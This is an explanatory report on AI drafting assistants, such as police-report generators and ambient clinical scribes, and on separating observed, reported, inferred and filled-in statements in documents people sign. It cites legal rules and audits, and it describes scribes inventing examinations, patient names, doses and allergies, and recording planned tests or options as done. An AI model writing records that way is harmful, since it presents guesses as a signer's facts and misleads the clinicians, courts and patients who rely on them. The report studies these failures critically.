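# How AI drafting assistants should separate observed facts from inferred content in documents people sign

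## What a signature vouches for, and how drafting assistants work

A drafting assistant is an AI system that writes a document for a person, the signer, to review and sign. Police officers use drafting assistants to turn body-camera audio into incident reports. Clinicians use ambient scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports that about 30% of physician practices had adopted them. Drafting assistants can also write affidavits and witness statements. The assistant works from a source record, which may be a recording, a transcript, a medical record or dictated notes. The signer is responsible for the truth of the document.

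A draft report can mix four kinds of content, all in the same past tense above one signature. An observed statement gives what the signer personally saw, heard, did or measured. In a report on a traffic stop, "The car crossed the centre line" is an observed statement if the officer watched it happen. A reported statement gives another person's words and attributes them to that person, as in "The driver said she had drunk two beers." An inferred statement is a conclusion that the model drew from the source record, such as "The driver was impaired" when nobody on the recording reached that conclusion. Filled-in content has no basis in the source record, such as a mention of a wet road when nothing in the record concerns the weather.

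### What the signer asserts

The meaning of that signature depends on the document. An affidavit is a written statement sworn before an official. Under section 1746 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a person can usually skip the official and give a written statement the same force by signing it, dating it and declaring "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct". Prosecutors can charge a false declaration of this kind as perjury, according to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual. "The foregoing" covers every sentence above the signature, including any that the signer skimmed.

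Signing a false statement is not in itself perjury. Section 118 of the California Penal Code covers a person who willfully states as true a material matter that the person knows to be false. Section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. In *People v. Bass* (1959), the California Court of Appeal read the two sections together and upheld the conviction of a man who had lied about a prescription. The court distinguished his case from an honest mistake or a justified belief, and added that speaking "rashly and recklessly" about something one does not know to be true might well be perjury. An officer who reads a draft carefully but misses an invented detail has probably not committed perjury, while one who signs without reading is much closer to it.

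Signing practices for police reports vary. In King County, Washington, prosecutor Daniel J. Clark reminded local police chiefs in a September 2024 memo, published in full by GeekWire, that officers assert under penalty of perjury that their reports are accurate. A clinical note ordinarily involves no oath, but the clinician's signature marks it as their own account of the encounter. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, that regulators and professional bodies require clear records made at the time.

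The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* is a more useful model for designers of drafting assistants. It requires affidavits and witness statements in the civil courts of England and Wales to indicate which statements come from the witness's own knowledge and which are matters of information or belief, and to give the source of the latter. The witness then signs a statement that they believe the facts are true, and may face proceedings for contempt of court if they make a false statement without an honest belief in its truth. Expert witnesses also vouch for the separation itself, using wording published by the Ministry of Justice to confirm that they have made clear which facts are within their own knowledge and which are not.

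### Personal knowledge, fact and opinion

These forms rest on the requirement of personal knowledge. Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern proof in US federal courts, allows a witness to testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The drafting committee's notes explain that the witness must have had an opportunity to observe the fact and must actually have observed it. The witness doesn't have to be certain and can testify to what he thinks he knows from his own perception.

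The notes also cover secondhand information. The officer at the traffic stop may have personal knowledge that the driver said she drank two beers, but not that she drank them. Deleting "the driver said" would leave a claim the officer cannot vouch for. Separate rules on hearsay decide whether a court will hear the driver's remark. Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also requires personal knowledge for affidavits and declarations that support or oppose summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

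Rule 701 allows a witness who is not testifying as an expert to give an opinion only if it is rationally based on the witness's own perception, helps the court, and does not depend on specialised knowledge. The committee acknowledges in its notes to Rule 701 that no rule can settle what counts as a "fact", and quotes an appeals court's list of things that people cannot describe without making inferences, such as identity, distance, weight and a person's manner of conduct. So an ordinary witness with some experience may say that a stain looked like blood, but only a qualified expert may say that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma. Federal agents may testify as ordinary witnesses that a man acted suspiciously, but they are giving expert testimony when they explain, from long experience, that he was using code words for drug quantities.

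An assistant therefore does better to ask whose perception each inference rests on than to strip out every inference, which cannot make a report safe. *§ 23.03 Opinion Rule*, a textbook chapter available on the legal database vLex, discusses a witness who was out of the room when someone struck a blow and later deduced what had happened. However sound her deduction, she has no personal knowledge. A language model working from a transcript is always in the same position. If it concludes from garbled speech that the driver was drunk, that conclusion rests on nobody's perception until the officer, who was there, reaches it too.

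These rules bind witnesses in court, not doctors typing up consultations, but they are still a good standard because the person who signs a document is the one lawyers will question about it.

### The four-part clinical note

Many clinical notes sort information by source into four parts, often abbreviated to SOAP. The subjective part contains the symptoms, history and worries the patient reports. The objective part contains examination findings, vital signs and test results. The assessment is the clinician's diagnosis or impression, and the plan sets out what should happen next.

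Readers rely on this convention. A temperature of 38.5°C in the subjective part means that the patient mentioned a reading. In the objective part, it means that someone measured it, unless the note marks it otherwise, and the next doctor may treat the patient based on it. The heading shows where the information came from, as "the patient said" does in an ordinary sentence, so moving a line to a different part can change its meaning.

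Ambient scribes do move lines in this way. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in roughly a third of the notes. Two of the products wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. In another case, a temperature the patient had taken at home appeared among the vital signs as an observed measurement.

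Opinion belongs in the assessment part, but it should be the clinician's. A diagnosis the clinician stated during the consultation looks identical there to one the model inferred from the symptoms.

### From the recording to the record

Drafting assistants work in similar ways for police and clinicians. A microphone records the encounter, speech recognition turns the sound into text, software labels the speakers, and a language model writes the draft. The signer reviews and approves it, and the document goes into a file. O'Kane and colleagues describe this sequence for the clinic. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes a similar one for body-camera audio, and criticises vendors for keeping police and everyone else in the legal system from seeing the algorithms that organise the report.

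Topaz and colleagues point out that an audio-based scribe cannot capture body language or visible distress. It also misses the smell of alcohol, the feel of a swollen joint or a hand moving towards a pocket, unless somebody describes them aloud. Observed statements in police reports and physical examinations are often about such details. The details have to come from the signer, and if the draft includes one that nobody spoke, the model supplied it.

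Speech recognition both loses and adds words. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Professional human transcribers have a word error rate of around 6%, O'Kane and colleagues report, and the best commercial system in a test on dictated orthodontic records scored 5.4%. But word error rate gives every word the same weight. In the orthodontic test, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Topaz and colleagues describe an older dictation error in which one wrong word changed "normal vascular flow" to "no vascular flow" and led to an unnecessary procedure. Systems also often miss or mistranscribe small sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's entire answer in a consultation. Recognition is also worse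 for Black patients and for non-native speakers of English.

The software also cannot make out some speech. In a memo, Clark objected that Draft One, a police product from the company Axon, "alone decides what parts of the audio are unintelligible". An officer who sees only the draft has no reason to suspect that any speech is missing.

Speaker labelling attaches each stretch of speech to a person. Topaz and colleagues write that current systems struggle with this and may attribute a patient's words to the clinician, or the clinician's words to the patient. In a police report, the same error could present a bystander's accusation as the officer's own account.

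The largest changes come when the language model writes the document. It must select, order and compress material, so it can produce an omission, which is something the source record establishes and the document should contain but does not. It can also add material that is not in the record. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next, given its instructions, the transcript and the draft so far. It learned those likelihoods largely from finished documents, which usually have their details filled in. Police reports give times, names and distances, and there are usually findings under the heading "Physical examination". So when a template supplies that heading and the transcript contains nothing to put under it, a plausible finding can still be the most likely continuation. The calculation itself does not distinguish words that came from the transcript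 from words that merely fit. In a passage from *Generative Suspicion* quoted by Criminal Legal News, the law professor Andrew Ferguson calls such a model "more like an infinite Magic 8 Ball than an encyclopedia". Later training can also encourage these additions if the people who rate drafts prefer the ones that look complete.

Developers can instruct or train a model to write a gap marker, a visible placeholder such as "[time not stated]", instead of filling in a missing detail. Axon told GeekWire that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript and that the company had calibrated the model to minimise speculation. However, Fox and colleagues found scribes on the market that supplied a patient's name when it was inaudible or a patient's sex when nobody had stated it, although they did not count how often the products flagged an unknown instead.

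A model can also distort something that is in the source record. One form of distortion is hardening, which means rewriting something tentative, planned or secondhand as definite, done or observed. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the patient still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception, but the note listed it as performed in clinic that day.

Review is supposed to catch these errors. A signer can correct a wrong sentence, but has to remember what happened to notice an omission. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes review harder. Clark's memo mentions an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. A reviewer shows automation bias if they know who was there but approve that sentence because everything around it is right.

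By the time someone signs a document, much of its provenance, the record of where each statement came from and who or what wrote and changed it, may be gone. When Clark wrote, Draft One kept neither its original draft nor a record of the officer's changes, so an officer challenged in court about the absent colleague could not have shown that the software had added that colleague to the report. Some clinical systems also delete the recording and transcript automatically. Other products preserve more. Amazon's HealthScribe, for instance, provides evidence links to the transcript. An evidence link points from a statement in the draft to the passage offered as its support.

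The signed document then goes to people who were not there, and the law often allows it to be used in place of testimony. Under Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit an organisation's routine records, including opinions and diagnoses, if someone with knowledge made them or supplied the information. The opposing party can keep them out by showing that their source or method of preparation makes them untrustworthy. A witness who has forgotten the events may have an earlier record read aloud if the witness made or adopted it while the memory was fresh and it accurately reflects what the witness knew. An officer, for example, may remember little of a traffic stop a year later. If the officer adopted an invented detail by signing the report, and nobody has caught it, the jury will hear that detail as the officer's recollection.

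The central problem is that the signer vouches for everything in the document, but the draft does not show which statements the signer is able to vouch for. An Arizona court faced this problem in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). A state trooper's report on a suspected drunk driver described the smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. It closed with a notice that an AI product, Truleo, had assisted, and that the content reflected "the officer's own observations and recollections". Judge Daniel Fenzel ordered the man's release, saying the court was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the allegations in whole or in part, and so could not determine probable cause at that stage. The trooper's department responded that under its policy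 the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against the camera footage. The trooper may well have done so, and the case can still go ahead. But the notice covered the whole narrative, so the judge could not tell the trooper's sentences from the software's.

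## Sorting each statement by where it came from

A sentence in a draft can hold several statements with different sources. "The driver smelled of alcohol and had come from a party" combines something the officer smelled with something the driver may have said or the model may have assumed. Sorting therefore starts with splitting sentences into single statements. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose labels for how AI text relates to its sources. They warn that the splitting is itself a consequential choice, because each piece must keep enough context to stay faithful. If software separates "she had drunk two beers" from "the driver said", it loses the source it was supposed to record.

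### Seven classes

The classification below adds device readings, standard phrases and contradictions to the observed, reported, inferred and filled-in content described earlier.

| Class | Test question | Clinical example | Police example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Did the signer personally see, hear, do or measure this? | "Tender when I pressed the upper abdomen" | "I saw the car cross the centre line" |
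| Reported | Did another person say this, and who? | "The patient says the pain wakes her at night" | "The shopkeeper said the man had a knife" |
| Measured by a device | Did an instrument produce this value, and who read it? | "Blood pressure 142/88, read by the nurse" | "Breath test 0.09 at 23:40" |
| Inferred | Does this follow from the source record, although nobody in it said so? | "Peptic ulcer disease", when the doctor only ordered tests | "The two men knew each other", because they used first names |
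| Standard phrase | Would this wording appear in most documents of the kind, whatever had happened? | "Alert, in no acute distress" | "I arrested him without incident" |
| Filled in | Is this a particular detail that nothing in the source record supplies? | "15 pack-years of smoking", when the patient gave the years but not the amount | "He ran north", when nobody gave a direction |
| Contradicted | Does something in the source record conflict with this? | "No swelling", after the doctor described swelling | "He refused the breath test", after he took it |

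It's best to check first whether the source record contradicts a statement, because a contradicted statement can look like any of the other kinds. The next step is to look for a passage in the record that contains the same information. If there is one, the statement is sorted by whether the passage records what the signer observed, what someone else observed or what an instrument measured. If there isn't, the statement is an inference, a standard phrase or filled-in content.

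Device readings need their own class because they reach a document by many routes. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature has made an observation and can vouch for having seen the number. If a nurse took it, or the patient took it at home, the doctor knows only what someone reported. The draft should record both the instrument and the person who read it.

When the signer states a conclusion aloud, such as "I think this is gastroenteritis", the draft can present it as the signer's own opinion. This report does not count such a statement as inferred, because it appears in the source record.

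Doctors and police officers were pasting in standard phrases from templates long before language models existed. These phrases are often true, but many are a problem because they assert an observation. The next reader of "Alert, in no acute distress" will take it to mean that somebody looked at the patient. In the civil courts of England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable, and wording that would fit any witness is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

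The boundary between inferred and filled-in content is the hardest to draw. Sarkar and colleagues note that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise, so the presence of a premise can't be the test. What kind of premise it is works better. To get from burning stomach pain and daily ibuprofen to a probable ulcer, a model needs general medical knowledge, which anyone can check. The smoking example is different:

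pack-years = packs smoked per day × years of smoking

A statement is filled-in content if it depends on a fact about the particular case that nobody supplied, even if the statement turns out to be right. For example, 15 years of smoking equals 15 pack-years only if the patient smoked a pack a day. At half a pack a day the figure is 7.5, and at two packs it is 30. Nobody supplied the patient's daily amount, so a figure of 15 pack-years is filled-in content.

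A reported statement needs a source as well as a label, because the English rules on witness statements require the source to be given. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Witness statements* describes a case where the court found a claimant's statement defective because it gave no source for some of its contents. An assistant that marks a line "reported" without recording who reported it would produce a statement with the same defect.

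### Source and confidence

Where a statement came from and how likely it is to be true are separate questions. Suppose an officer arrives at a shop with a broken window and finds a man beside it with a bleeding hand and glass in his sleeve. The man almost certainly broke the window, but the officer is inferring this, having not seen it happen. Later the officer watches a car pull away at dusk and thinks it was dark blue, which is an observation even though it may well be wrong. If a lawyer asks "Did you see him break it?", the question is about the source, so the answer is no, however sure the officer is that he did it.

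A single confidence score per sentence would hide this. The statement about the broken window would score higher than the one about the blue car, which would nudge the officer to check the wrong one.

A plain "supported" label has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show what kind of support a statement has. Sarkar and colleagues gave four commercial systems a paragraph about a fictional company that included the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" and asked for its revenue. One system repeated the figure and another rounded it to "over $847 million". A third wrote "revenue" for "total revenue", which assumes that the two terms mean the same thing. A checker could label all of these "supported", along with "the company is doing well", which depends on somebody's idea of doing well. Sarkar and colleagues want labels to show the kind of support, so that readers know which statements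 to check closely. They have not yet tested whether people can apply their proposed labels consistently.

Even careful designs confuse a statement's source with its certainty. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of language models that turns a discharge summary, the account a hospital writes when a patient leaves, into a dated timeline. An event gets the tag "exact" only if a date appears in the event's own text. If the model has to work the date out, for instance by counting from the day of admission, the tag is "approximate". These tags record where a date came from, but the prompt for the final summary turns "approximate" into the word "approximately". In one of the prompt's worked examples, a breathing tube removed "on postoperative day three" becomes one removed "Approximately on 2000-01-03". If the date of the operation is known, the date the tube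 came out is exact, even though it was calculated.

The same prompt also rightly instructs the model to treat "approximately" as qualifying the date and never the event, so uncertainty about when a patient arrived must not become "the patient was likely admitted".

### Should a reasonable inference count as supported?

The strongest disagreement in this area concerns inferences that are probably right. The case for accepting them comes from Augnito Research, part of a company that sells clinical documentation software. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, sort the claims in a clinical note into five tiers:

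| Tier | Example from the study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | The patient mentions a headache and the note records a headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or equivalent drug name | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper-stomach pain and antacid use become "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | "No family history" becomes a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
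| 5. Contradiction | The patient denies alcohol and the note records something alcohol-related | Hallucinated |

(The tier 4 example is really a contradiction too. A fairer one, which the study uses elsewhere, is a family history of colorectal cancer that nobody mentioned.)

The team took 100 anonymised transcripts of consultations from several specialties and had a language model write a SOAP note for each. It then had an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) check the notes under two sets of instructions. The strict judge flagged every claim that nobody had directly stated. The inference-aware judge accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any "medically reasonable inference". It looked for support in all four parts of the note, checked medical vocabularies and drug lists, and labelled a claim a hallucination only when it had found no support by any of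 these routes. The strict judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, the inference-aware judge 9.1%, and human annotators 10.4%.

Some of that drop comes from correcting the strict judge's mistakes. It rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. A scribe shouldn't be marked down for translations like these. In Vachhani and colleagues' claim-by-claim comparison for one consultation, the two judges differ on ten claims, of which five are such translations and five are inferences or standard phrases. The study has no such split for all 100 consultations, so we can't tell how much of the 26-point drop comes from vocabulary and how much from accepting new conclusions.

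The match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks. The study compares only averages, and two reviewers can each flag about a tenth of the claims but flag different ones. It doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with one another. The inference-aware judge also got a new prompt and a new store of medical knowledge at the same time, so the effect of each is unknown. Fox and colleagues found in their own audit that a reviewer's instructions can greatly change an error rate. Augnito also has an interest in the result, because a definition that accepts more inferences makes its product look better. Fox and colleagues class the study as a vendor team's work on its own product.

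None of this answers the main argument, which is about incentives. Vachhani and colleagues argue that developers who penalise a model for every conclusion nobody spoke aloud will train it to stop drawing conclusions. The resulting notes would be faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete, and perhaps dangerous. Doctors often don't voice their suspicions during a consultation, but the notes for a patient who has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen every day should still include a working diagnosis.

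Physicians interpret what they hear and don't merely transcribe it, which is a good reason to include a diagnosis in the note. It is a much weaker reason to let a language model add one unmarked in the physician's name, because a diagnosis can be a sound inference from the transcript and still not be one the signer reached.

In the study's sample consultation, the doctor examines a man with stomach pain, orders a test for the bacterium *H. pylori*, stops his ibuprofen and starts a drug to protect his stomach lining. When the man asks whether it is serious, the doctor answers that they will need to do some tests. The assessment in the generated note begins "Peptic ulcer disease", without the "likely" that appears in the study's tier 3 example. An ulcer is a reasonable guess and may be what the doctor had in mind, but the next person to open the file will find a diagnosis that the doctor had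 put off giving.

The plan has the same problem. It includes a possible referral to a stomach specialist if the symptoms persist, which the doctor never mentioned. The inference-aware judge accepts the referral because guidelines recommend it, even though the note presents it as the doctor's own plan.

"Alert, in no acute distress" also passes. The judge is instructed to accept the phrase if the patient's vital signs are normal, and the study cites normal vitals to explain the verdict, but the transcript contains no vital signs. Even if it did, a normal pulse would not show that anyone had looked at how the man was sitting or whether he was grimacing, and he had just described his pain as "pretty bad". This doctor was in the room and may be able to confirm the phrase from memory, but nobody could do that after a telephone call.

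Other evaluators judge inferences differently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit by Fox and colleagues, contains a judge prompt with a worked example about chest pain. The patient has had the pain for "a while", maybe a year, and has never had heart tests. The doctor orders an ECG and a stress test, but the note records a 12-month history of stable angina. The model answer classes this as "substantive over-reach" because a clinician would come away believing that the patient had a confirmed diagnosis. This test depends on whether the sentence would mislead a reader, whereas the five tiers depend on whether a trained clinician could have drawn the conclusion, so the same sentence can pass one test and fail the other.

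The distinction also matters legally in Australia. The country's medical regulator, the TGA, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records, transcribes and translates, without adding clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. A scribe that generates an unstated diagnosis is a medical device, according to GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*. This applies whether or not the diagnosis is sound. Many products may already count as medical devices under this rule. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, published by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), quotes the regulator's finding that users report scribes "frequently" proposing diagnoses or treatments beyond the clinician's own.

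When someone will sign a document, the assistant has to check whether each inference is reasonable and whether the signer made it. The inference-aware judge checks only whether it is reasonable. Concern about incomplete notes is a reason to keep reasonable inferences, but the assistant can still label them. A doctor who sees "peptic ulcer disease" marked as the software's suggestion can quickly adopt it as their own opinion.

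The case for labelling is even stronger in police work, where a defence lawyer will ask the officer when and why they concluded that a driver was drunk.

### Evidence grades and excess precision

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each sentence of a discharge summary one of four grades for how well the patient's hospital records support it. The system first checks whether the sentence conflicts with the records, and if so grades it E4. Otherwise it scores the strength of the support. A score below a set threshold gives E3, meaning no support. Above the threshold, the sentence gets E1 if the support is explicit and E2 if it is indirect.

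E2 is close to the inferred class. In Ye and colleagues' example, a patient has taken metformin for a long time and the summary states that the patient has diabetes, although the records contain no such diagnosis. The inference is good because metformin is mainly a diabetes drug, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. The E2 grade reflects that doubt, but the final verdict does not, because the system's rules require every sentence passed as not hallucinated to be either E1 or E2. A hospital that displayed only the verdict would show inferred and documented diagnoses in the same way.

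Even an E1 grade doesn't establish that the signer knows a statement is true, because a diagnosis code that another department entered years ago counts as explicit support. The grades measure how strong the evidence is but don't record who supplied it, so an assistant would need to store the source next to the grade.

The system is fairly good at finding contradictions. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the best model caught 90.9% of the E4 errors, and 76.5% of its E4 alarms were correct. However, the researchers created the errors by having a model rewrite sentences to contradict the records or describe invented events. Their scores cover only E3 and E4, so they don't measure how well the system does the harder job of separating explicit from indirect support.

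Zhang and colleagues are much stricter about inference. Their rubric classifies any causal, diagnostic or prognostic conclusion that the source note does not explicitly state as an "unwarranted inference". It counts as a hallucination however plausible it is, so diabetes inferred from metformin would fail. Reasoning that a clinician wrote in the note is allowed. This suits their task of extracting events from a finished document, where the tool should not add diagnoses. A scribe has a harder task because its readers expect an assessment and need it to be the signer's.

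The rubric also has a rule for telling a distorted statement from an invented one. The reviewer checks whether the new statement is a version, even a bad one, of any assertion in the source. If so, the error is a distortion, and the reviewer picks a code such as "uncertainty lost" or "conditionality lost". Otherwise, it is an invention. Hardening is always a distortion, because it starts from a tentative statement in the source.

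Excess precision has its own codes. One is for a date more precise than the note supports, such as a full date when only the month is known, and another is for a date attached to something that should have none. The tagging model's prompt includes the principle that "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one". The rubric for invented content covers details the source never gave, such as a dose or a quantity.

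These errors are easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues had reviewers, guided by clinicians, check all 15,891 events that the best-performing model extracted from 52 discharge summaries. The reviewers corrected 629 errors, of which 608 concerned time. In 175 of those, the model had tied a standing fact to the hospital stay, usually a drug that the patient already took at home. The LLM judge missed 169 of the 175. The 21 errors that didn't concern time included drugs that the model listed as "twice daily" when the note didn't say so. The overall error rate was low, at about 4%, but an assistant evidently needs to check whether a statement is more exact than its source allows, as well as whether it has a source.

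### A telephone consultation in ten statements

The following invented consultation puts the classes to work on a whole note. On Tuesday 3 November 2026, a GP telephones a man about a rash. He tells her that it came up yesterday, that it is a band of little blisters on the left side of his chest, and that it burns. His thermometer at home showed 37.9°C this morning. She remarks that he sounds a bit hoarse. She would normally look at the rash, she tells him, but can't do that over the phone. She sends a prescription for aciclovir, an antiviral drug, to his pharmacy while they talk, and asks him to book a blood test with reception. She never names a condition or mentions a dose. The ambient scribe writes:

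> Onset 2 November 2026. Temperature 37.9°C. On examination, band of small blisters on left chest. Voice hoarse. Alert, in no acute distress. Diagnosis: shingles. Aciclovir prescribed, 800 mg five times daily for seven days. Blood test done today.

| | Statement in the note | What the recording contains | Class | How likely it is to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rash began on 2 November 2026 | "Yesterday", on a call dated 3 November | Inferred | Nearly certain, if his memory is right |
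| 2 | Temperature 37.9°C | The patient's account of his own thermometer | Measured by a device, reported by the patient | Probable; nobody checked the thermometer |
| 3 | The GP examined the patient | The GP's remark that she could not look at the rash | Contradicted | False |
| 4 | There is a band of small blisters on the left chest | The patient's description | Reported | Probable |
| 5 | His voice was hoarse | The GP's remark that he sounded "a bit hoarse" | Observed | Uncertain, over a phone line |
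| 6 | He was alert and in no acute distress | Nothing | Standard phrase | Unknown |
| 7 | He has shingles | The symptoms and the prescription, but no diagnosis | Inferred | Very likely |
| 8 | The GP prescribed aciclovir | The GP telling him that she was sending the prescription | Observed | Nearly certain |
| 9 | The dose was 800 mg five times daily for seven days | Nothing about the dose | Filled in | Plausible; it is a usual adult dose for shingles |
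| 10 | He had a blood test today | The GP asking him to book one | Contradicted | False |

Fox and colleagues found real cases of several of these errors in their audit, and also found a scribe turning "yesterday" into a calendar date.

Statements 3 and 4 come from the same sentence. A checker that graded the whole sentence would either approve a claim about an examination that never took place or reject a useful description of the rash. If the statements are graded separately, the description can stay, with the patient as its source.

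The published schemes would classify the shingles diagnosis differently. A one-sided band of burning blisters and a prescription for aciclovir strongly suggest shingles, so the inference-aware judge would probably accept the diagnosis, and Ye and colleagues' grades would probably make it an E2. Under Zhang and colleagues' rubric, it is an unwarranted inference. The classification here records it as very likely right but not stated by the GP, since only she can make it her diagnosis.

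By contrast, the GP heard the hoarseness herself, so she can vouch for it. But she said "a bit", and leaving that out makes the note stronger than her remark. The connection may also have been poor. The standard phrase in statement 6 could also be replaced with something she heard, such as that he spoke in full sentences, but she would have to supply that detail.

The dose counts as filled in, because the note records what this GP prescribed for this man and the recording doesn't include the dose. Some people might reasonably class it as inferred, since it is a usual dose for shingles, but the GP might have chosen a lower one because of his kidneys. It is easy to correct, because the actual dose is on the prescription she sent.

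## How drafts turn inferences and guesses into apparent facts

Fox and colleagues' August 2026 audit of three ambient scribes gives the most detailed count of errors like those in the invented note. They ran 142 consultations through the products, collected 565 notes, and verified at least one error in 177 of them (31.3%).

### How the audit worked

No real patients took part. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of UK doctors with actors playing the patients, and 45 were simulated US clinic visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. The planted details did not raise the overall error rate, since 18.3% of the notes on those scripts contained a verified error, compared with 43.4% of the notes on the UK recordings. Products B and C received replayed audio. Product A received ready-made transcripts and wrote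 two notes per consultation, using two templates.

A language model then read every note twelve times, looking for one named kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject the finding if they could defend the note at all. A third model settled disagreements, and 618 findings remained.

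The twelve passes overlapped, so several findings can describe one mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The share of notes with at least one error is safer to quote because double counting can't inflate it.

Clinicians formally assessed only 33 of the 618 findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 that she saw. The samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged every one a genuine error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models were too strict or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever a reviewer put in front of them. Either way, the 31.3% result depends on the demanding review standard used and isn't a fixed property of the products. The researchers work for Composo, which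 sells tools for evaluating AI, but they tested none of its products.

None of the three scribes had access to a patient record. In many clinics, the software would already have the patient's name, sex and date of visit. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without the invented identities and dates, which account for 137 of the findings, and it fell to 24.8%. Only 37 of the 177 flagged notes had no other problems.

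That lower figure is not an estimate for scribes connected to a patient's record, because the record might prevent other errors too and could also bring in statements that nobody made during the visit. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe using a connected scribe at a hospital in Amsterdam. They say the software can match a spoken "diuretic" to a documented prescription for furosemide, 20 mg once daily. This is useful, but a prescription shows what a doctor ordered, which may differ from what the patient takes. Because the drug name and dose come from the chart, the note should not present them as the patient's own account.

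### What the scribes got wrong

The table lists the types of failure that turn an inference, a plan or a gap into an apparent fact. Each count is a number of findings, so the number of consultations behind it matters as much as the count itself.

| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Relative time turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | B, C |
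| History written as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Advice never given, or symptoms never asked about | 20 | 8 | B, C |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A, C |
| Unmeasured or corrupted value entered as a vital sign | 13 | 4 | B, C |

The invented examinations come from ten consultations whose transcripts show that nobody examined the patient, including the earlier example of a telephone call about a rash. Each one records something reported as if it had been observed. Fox and colleagues could not say how many other consultations in their collection took place by telephone, so the rate of this failure is unknown.

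The same change happens to numbers in the false vital signs. The scribe recorded the home temperature reading mentioned earlier as if the clinic had taken it, and also garbled the value, from 37°C to 13.7°C. Any doctor would notice 13.7°C, since no living patient could have that temperature. But if the doctor corrected only the number, the reading would still look as if the clinic had taken it.

The clearest cases of drafts turning plans into apparent facts are planned tests recorded as done, such as the ECG that the patient still had to arrange with reception. Drafts can also record options as decisions. In another consultation, the clinician discussed two antibiotics as alternatives, and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. The next doctor might wait for the result of a test that nobody has booked, or believe that the patient is taking two antibiotics.

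The audit probably undercounts hardening, where a note records plans or possibilities as done or definite. The pass that looked for it produced 552 candidates, and the reviewing models upheld only 25 of them, the lowest share for any kind of error. Other passes found the rest of the cases in the table. A wrong dose is easy to prove from a transcript, but it is a matter of judgement whether a doctor's "we'll get that sorted" justifies "arranged", and the models were told to give the note the benefit of the doubt.

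In one case of invented advice, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. The note recorded that the clinician had discussed them during the consultation. A signer is the best witness to their own conduct, and a false entry about it can cause trouble later. If the patient has a bleed and complains that nobody warned them, the clinic will cite the note as evidence that the clinician did.

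Invented identities are the most frequent failure in the table, and the one that access to patient records would do most to prevent. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the scribe described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, so the scribe used Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to patient records would have both names on file, but records can't fill every gap in the audio. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. An entry like that could make doctors withhold aspirin, which they give for suspected heart attacks.

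The date findings are weaker evidence against the products. A patient said a pain "started yesterday", and the note gave the onset as "mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The scribe had counted back from the day the researchers ran the recording. In a real clinic that calculation could be correct, but the note would still present the date as the patient's statement. The reviewing models rated only two of the 44 date findings as highly important. Inferred dates may matter more outside medicine, since an exact date in an affidavit can decide whether an alibi holds.

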